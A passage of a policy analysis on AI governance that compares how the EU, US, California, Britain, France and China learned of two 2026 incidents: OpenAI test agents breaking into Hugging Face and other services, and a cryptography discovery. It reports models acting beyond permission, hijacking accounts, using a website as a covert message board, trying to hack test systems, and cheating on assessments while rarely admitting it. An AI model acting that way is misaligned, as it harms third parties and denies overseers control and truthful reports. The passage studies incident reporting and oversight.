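Critics say the AI Office's procedure is too slow for a technology that changes within months. The office may have to request documents, hold a dialogue, arrange an evaluation and hear the company's defence before it acts, and the company can challenge its decision in court. The Commission was still consulting on detailed rules for evaluations and fines around the time its powers began, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

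The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that the Commission also enforces directly, gives some indication of how quickly enforcement might move. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023, four months after the law's duties began to apply to the largest platforms, and fined it €120 million two years later, in December 2025. Christoph points out that early investigations still led platforms to take the law more seriously, because they saw the Commission using it.

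In an emergency, ordering a model's withdrawal quickly matters more than fining its provider quickly. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires an evaluation before ordering extra safeguards, but not before ordering a model's restriction or withdrawal. The dialogue beforehand is also optional. The AI Office can therefore legally act quickly if it has good evidence, but a company that refused would face a fine, not an immediate shutdown by officials.

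### Unclear thresholds

The computing threshold is a crude measure of danger because a developer can improve a model without much more training, for instance by giving it longer to reason before it answers, and can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. The European Commission says in *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* that the 10^25 figure is under review. Companies can also dispute the presumption of systemic risk by showing that a model's abilities do not justify it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

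The 10^25 threshold is only a starting point. Because the Commission can designate smaller models, a developer that stayed just under it could not be sure of escaping the duties. The Commission can also change the figure itself, subject to a veto by Parliament or the member states. But the definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health, security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole", which leaves companies much more to argue about than the fixed casualty and damage figures in the American state laws.

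### Dependence on what companies disclose

The most serious criticism is that the evidence comes from developers, who test their own models, write their own risk assessments and decide when an event counts as a serious incident. CSIS notes that the act does not require third-party evaluations. The code of practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators but allows exceptions, for example when a company cannot find a qualified one. Gao reports that in the summer of 2026 Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one AI incident from a company's blog post.

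Unlike Britain's institute, the AI Office can legally demand access and check a company's claims, and it can now hear from employees directly. These powers answer the criticism in principle, but 36 people cannot examine every important model in depth. The Commission also has no intelligence service or weapons laboratory, and national security remains with the member states, so the Commission depends on them for some of the knowledge needed to test for the worst dangers.

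A model that a company uses only for its own research probably falls outside the act, because the rules cover models offered on the EU market. The AI Office might hear nothing about a dangerous model until the company decided to sell it. California's law also covers internal use.

### One supervisor without a backup

Because Brussels has exclusive power, member states cannot compete for AI companies by being lenient with their models, nor can they be stricter. California passed its own frontier AI law when Washington changed course, but France could not do the same if the Commission stopped enforcing the rules. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. If the request concerns an AI system, the office must answer within four months, but it may refuse.

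The risk is real because the Commission is a political body that also wants a European AI industry, and some of the AI Office's units promote AI research and adoption. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 critics in Europe were already attacking the pace and funding of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised to keep enforcing the act and argued, as South Korea's science ministry does, that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

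## Two AI incidents of 2026 and how governments learned of them

In the second half of 2026, governments learned in different ways of two incidents involving dangerous AI capabilities. In July, during an internal OpenAI test, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The developers had told the US government before they told the public.

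### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in the intruder's log. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose agent it was.

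OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's first relevant security alert to 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and went public the next day. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports a different account, from two people who told Reuters that OpenAI realised its role after Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. In both accounts, OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement.

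OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over related activity, but the leaders handling it did not understand how significant the earlier signs were. This resembles one of Tran's four failures, in which a record exists but never reaches a decision-maker. OpenAI later concluded that the monitoring it was using by late August, improved with lessons from its investigation, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had not run such monitoring on the July tests.

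No reporting deadline in the AI laws could have shortened this delay, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have produced a report until about 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

### What American authorities did

The FBI was probably the first government body to learn of the incident, because Hugging Face had contacted it before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business. It can investigate crimes, but American hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

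Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request before launching it in July, DW reported. But the main model in the intrusion was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

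Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to request a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI seemed not to have detected the activity as it happened. By then the company had disclosed that its models had also compromised accounts on other services.

California, where OpenAI is based, had a law on frontier AI incidents, SB 53, but the state concluded that the event fell below the law's reporting threshold. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the law covers incidents without harm only in a narrow category for models that deceive their developers. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier and stricter SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of an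 incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request.

The most detailed public accounts came from outside government. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It set this rule itself, and no American authority had the power to require it.

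### Which incidents reached the AI Office

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion directly. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If that is right, OpenAI told Brussels on 20 or 21 July, within about a day of finding out. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of an incident from a company's blog post, but he may have meant a different incident.

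Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The official's statement shows that the EU had advance notice, but not whether Anthropic filed a formal report under the AI Act.

OpenAI did file one about Hugging Face. It did not file one about two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September:

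- In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers revealed this in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.
- Agents also used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

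The AI Office already knew about the RubyGems incident when Euractiv asked and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had sent no official report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading its reporting duty narrowly, since Hugging Face was the most serious of its known incidents.

According to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), Reuters published researchers' findings on 16 September that OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. The same day, OpenAI disclosed more cases of unexpected model behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Researchers outside the company had therefore found two sets of incidents that governments had not made public.

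The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to model developers in August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told the companies to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

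In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to a summary in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the first requests concerned security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

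Four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission had asked harder questions than any other authority but had not publicly imposed a penalty. It had obtained a formal report and a legal basis for requesting more information, which California could not obtain.

### Did the AI Act require a report?

The legal basis is disputed because the act has an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

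Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption covered this case because the test was internal and the model was unreleased. On his reading, the reporting duty applies only to models already on the market, so there was no clear route for reporting the intrusion to the AI Office. Lawyers quoted in press coverage of the Commission's inquiry raised the same objection.

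Legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, they conclude that OpenAI did have to report the incident, though future incidents may fall outside the duty.

According to OpenAI, the unreleased model drove the intrusion, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that month. If Sol was already on the EU market when the intrusion happened, an exemption for testing before release would not fit Sol well. OpenAI could have relied on the exemption with more confidence if only the research model had been involved.

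The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer for the Commission might argue that a test became real-world testing when it reached another company's live systems. This argument seems strained, since the legislators had planned trials in mind, not accidental escapes.

Even without the exemption, a company could dispute whether the incident was serious. The act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Hugging Face lost limited data and had to rebuild part of its systems. That might count as serious harm to property, but the act does not say how much harm is serious. The voluntary code, which OpenAI signed, is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

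Küsters compares the gap with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He recommends that the Commission explain, in the code or in guidance, how companies should report incidents from testing before release. This would help, but guidance cannot extend a duty beyond the act's text. If the courts accepted the broad reading of the exemption, the EU would have to amend the law.

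OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion despite this uncertainty. The Commission had lowered the legal risk of reporting by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. The intrusion was also about to become public, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. Its decisions on the RubyGems and German website incidents, which were less damaging and initially unknown to the public, are a better test of what the reporting duty achieves when a company could stay quiet.

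### Britain, France and China

Britain has no rule that would have required OpenAI to tell the government anything, but its AI Security Institute had evidence from its own testing. In the same week as OpenAI's announcement, the institute disclosed that a model it was testing had tried to hack its test systems, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. The institute did not name the developer, said the attempt had caused no damage, and strengthened its security. It had also found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in capability assessments, and that models rarely admitted this when questioned.

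Britain understood this type of danger as well as anyone because it employs people who test models, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop a test or disclose an earlier incident. Its understanding also depended on access to models, and two months later the White House asked the companies to withhold that access.

France had ties to the victim, Hugging Face, which has three French founders and an office in Paris. But under the AI Act, only the Commission could act against OpenAI over its models. French authorities might have been involved through criminal law, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion to unnamed "law enforcement agencies". They could also have acted under data protection law if the intruder had reached personal data. On 16 July the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers.

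China had no formal role, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. Its regulators could learn of the incidents from the public disclosures, like everyone else. Hugging Face did use a Chinese model to investigate the attack. It first asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own computers.

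If a similar intrusion had happened between two Chinese companies and been serious enough, China's cybersecurity rules would have required the victim to report it. SB 53 and the AI Act instead rely on the model's developer to report. In July the victim knew about a week before the developer did, so requiring victims to report would have alerted the authorities sooner. But the victim did not know whose model was responsible, so only a reporting duty on the developer could have given the authorities that information.

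### The cryptography finding

The second event was a discovery rather than an attack. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before announcing the findings on 5 December 2026 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They named no algorithms and are withholding the methods.

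The two companies say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which protect data against future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The timing suggests that the NSA already knew about the findings. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but it too saw no immediate threat. The Record reported this in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

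The information therefore passed from the companies to the US government, and from there to the British government. The two countries' signals intelligence agencies have cooperated since the 1940s. The US government shared the information even though it had asked the same two companies in September to keep new models from Britain's AI testers. British officials may find it easier to learn about AI dangers through intelligence agencies than through the institute they created for that purpose.

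None of the reporting duties described earlier clearly applied. A mathematical discovery in a laboratory injures nobody, disrupts no network and involves no loss of control, so it falls outside the definitions in California, the EU and China. The companies told Washington voluntarily. The finding probably matters to far more people than the Hugging Face intrusion, since banks, hospitals and governments all rely on cryptography. Reporting thresholds that depend on harm do not cover dangerous knowledge that nobody has used yet.

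Secrecy gives organisations time to change their systems, but it may not last. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a third developer, or a foreign intelligence service with a capable model, could find them too. Withholding the algorithms' names also keeps the public from knowing who is exposed. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the announcement. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

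Telling one government first also raises a question of trust. The National Security Agency protects American networks and also breaks foreign codes. A weakness in a common algorithm could help it break those codes until other countries replace the algorithm. No public evidence suggests that it has used these findings this way, but governments that heard later have reason to ask whether it has.

### Who knew, when and with what power

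| Case | Who learned | When | From whom | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | FBI | By 16 July | Hugging Face | Investigate a crime |
| Hugging Face | EU AI Office | Before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | OpenAI | From 2 August, demand evidence, impose fines or recall models |
| Hugging Face | White House | Soon after 21 July at the latest | A briefing | Ask for delays and restrict exports |
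| Hugging Face | California | 21 July at the latest | Public announcement at the latest | Sue if OpenAI broke its own safety framework |
| Hugging Face | Britain, France and China | 21 July at the latest | Public announcement at the latest | Give OpenAI no orders about its models |
| Cryptography | US government | Before 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Change its own networks and advise others |
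| Cryptography | Britain's cybersecurity agency | Early December | US government | Check the finding and advise British organisations |
| Cryptography | EU, California and China | 5 December at the latest | Public announcement at the latest | Warn organisations to change their cryptography |

Recalling a model, the strongest power in the table, would not solve the cryptography problem. The Commission could remove a model from the EU market, but every system that used the algorithm would still be vulnerable. Governments can only help organisations replace the algorithm on millions of computers, and the owners often do not know which algorithms their computers use.

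### Does state structure explain the differences?

In July, the victim told the authorities before the developer knew anything. In December, the developers found the danger and told the US government before the public. The difference came from who made the discovery and whether that company wanted officials to know. State structure cannot explain it, because no country's structure changed between July and December.

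The reporting threshold explains better than federalism why OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion to California. A unitary country with SB 53 as its national law would not have required a report either, and a lower threshold in California would have required one regardless of the federal government's position. Federalism mattered afterwards, because it let California propose its own measures, including emergency shutdown powers, while Congress and the White House were still arguing over whether states should regulate AI at all.

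American authorities were well placed to learn of the incidents partly because both developers and the victim have their headquarters in the United States. The FBI was therefore an obvious place to report the intrusion, and Washington an obvious place to report the cryptographic weaknesses. Britain, a unitary state, would probably have heard first if the same companies had been based in London. But California, where both developers are based, apparently received no early notice that would have triggered its law.

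The EU is a partial exception. OpenAI reported to a regulator on another continent, and that regulator later demanded more. Centralization may have helped, because OpenAI had one office to notify instead of 27. The size of the EU market and the fines probably mattered more, since a company with nothing to lose can ignore one office as easily as many. The same office received no official report about RubyGems, so having one contact point did not make OpenAI's reporting complete.

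Trust seems to matter most when no law applies. The companies trusted the US government with information they would not tell the public, and the US government trusted the British government with it. As far as is publicly known, neither the EU nor California was part of that early exchange. A legal duty to report could reduce this dependence on personal and political relationships, but companies might then share less than they do now if they feared that several governments would have the same information.

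Two cases are too few to rank these explanations precisely. The sample is also biased, because no comparison can include an incident that a developer successfully concealed. The RubyGems incident was not public for about four months, until researchers outside OpenAI and government published their findings.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

After a US–China summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).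 The US Treasury secretary also spoke of an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included it.

An incident channel could be most useful when a country cannot tell whether an attack is deliberate. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American intelligence agency, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. The channel could also carry warnings about a model that is copying itself across borders.

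The cryptography finding is a harder case because telling Beijing which algorithms are weak would help Chinese banks protect themselves but might also help Chinese intelligence read American messages. Washington is therefore likely to use the channel for accidents that both sides want to stop, and to share discoveries with military value only with its allies.

China's record with crisis lines is another reason for caution. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Even when both sides answer, officials can share only what they know. If Beijing had called on 14 July to ask about an AI agent attacking from American servers, the FBI might have known of one victim, but nobody in Washington could yet have said that the agent belonged to OpenAI.
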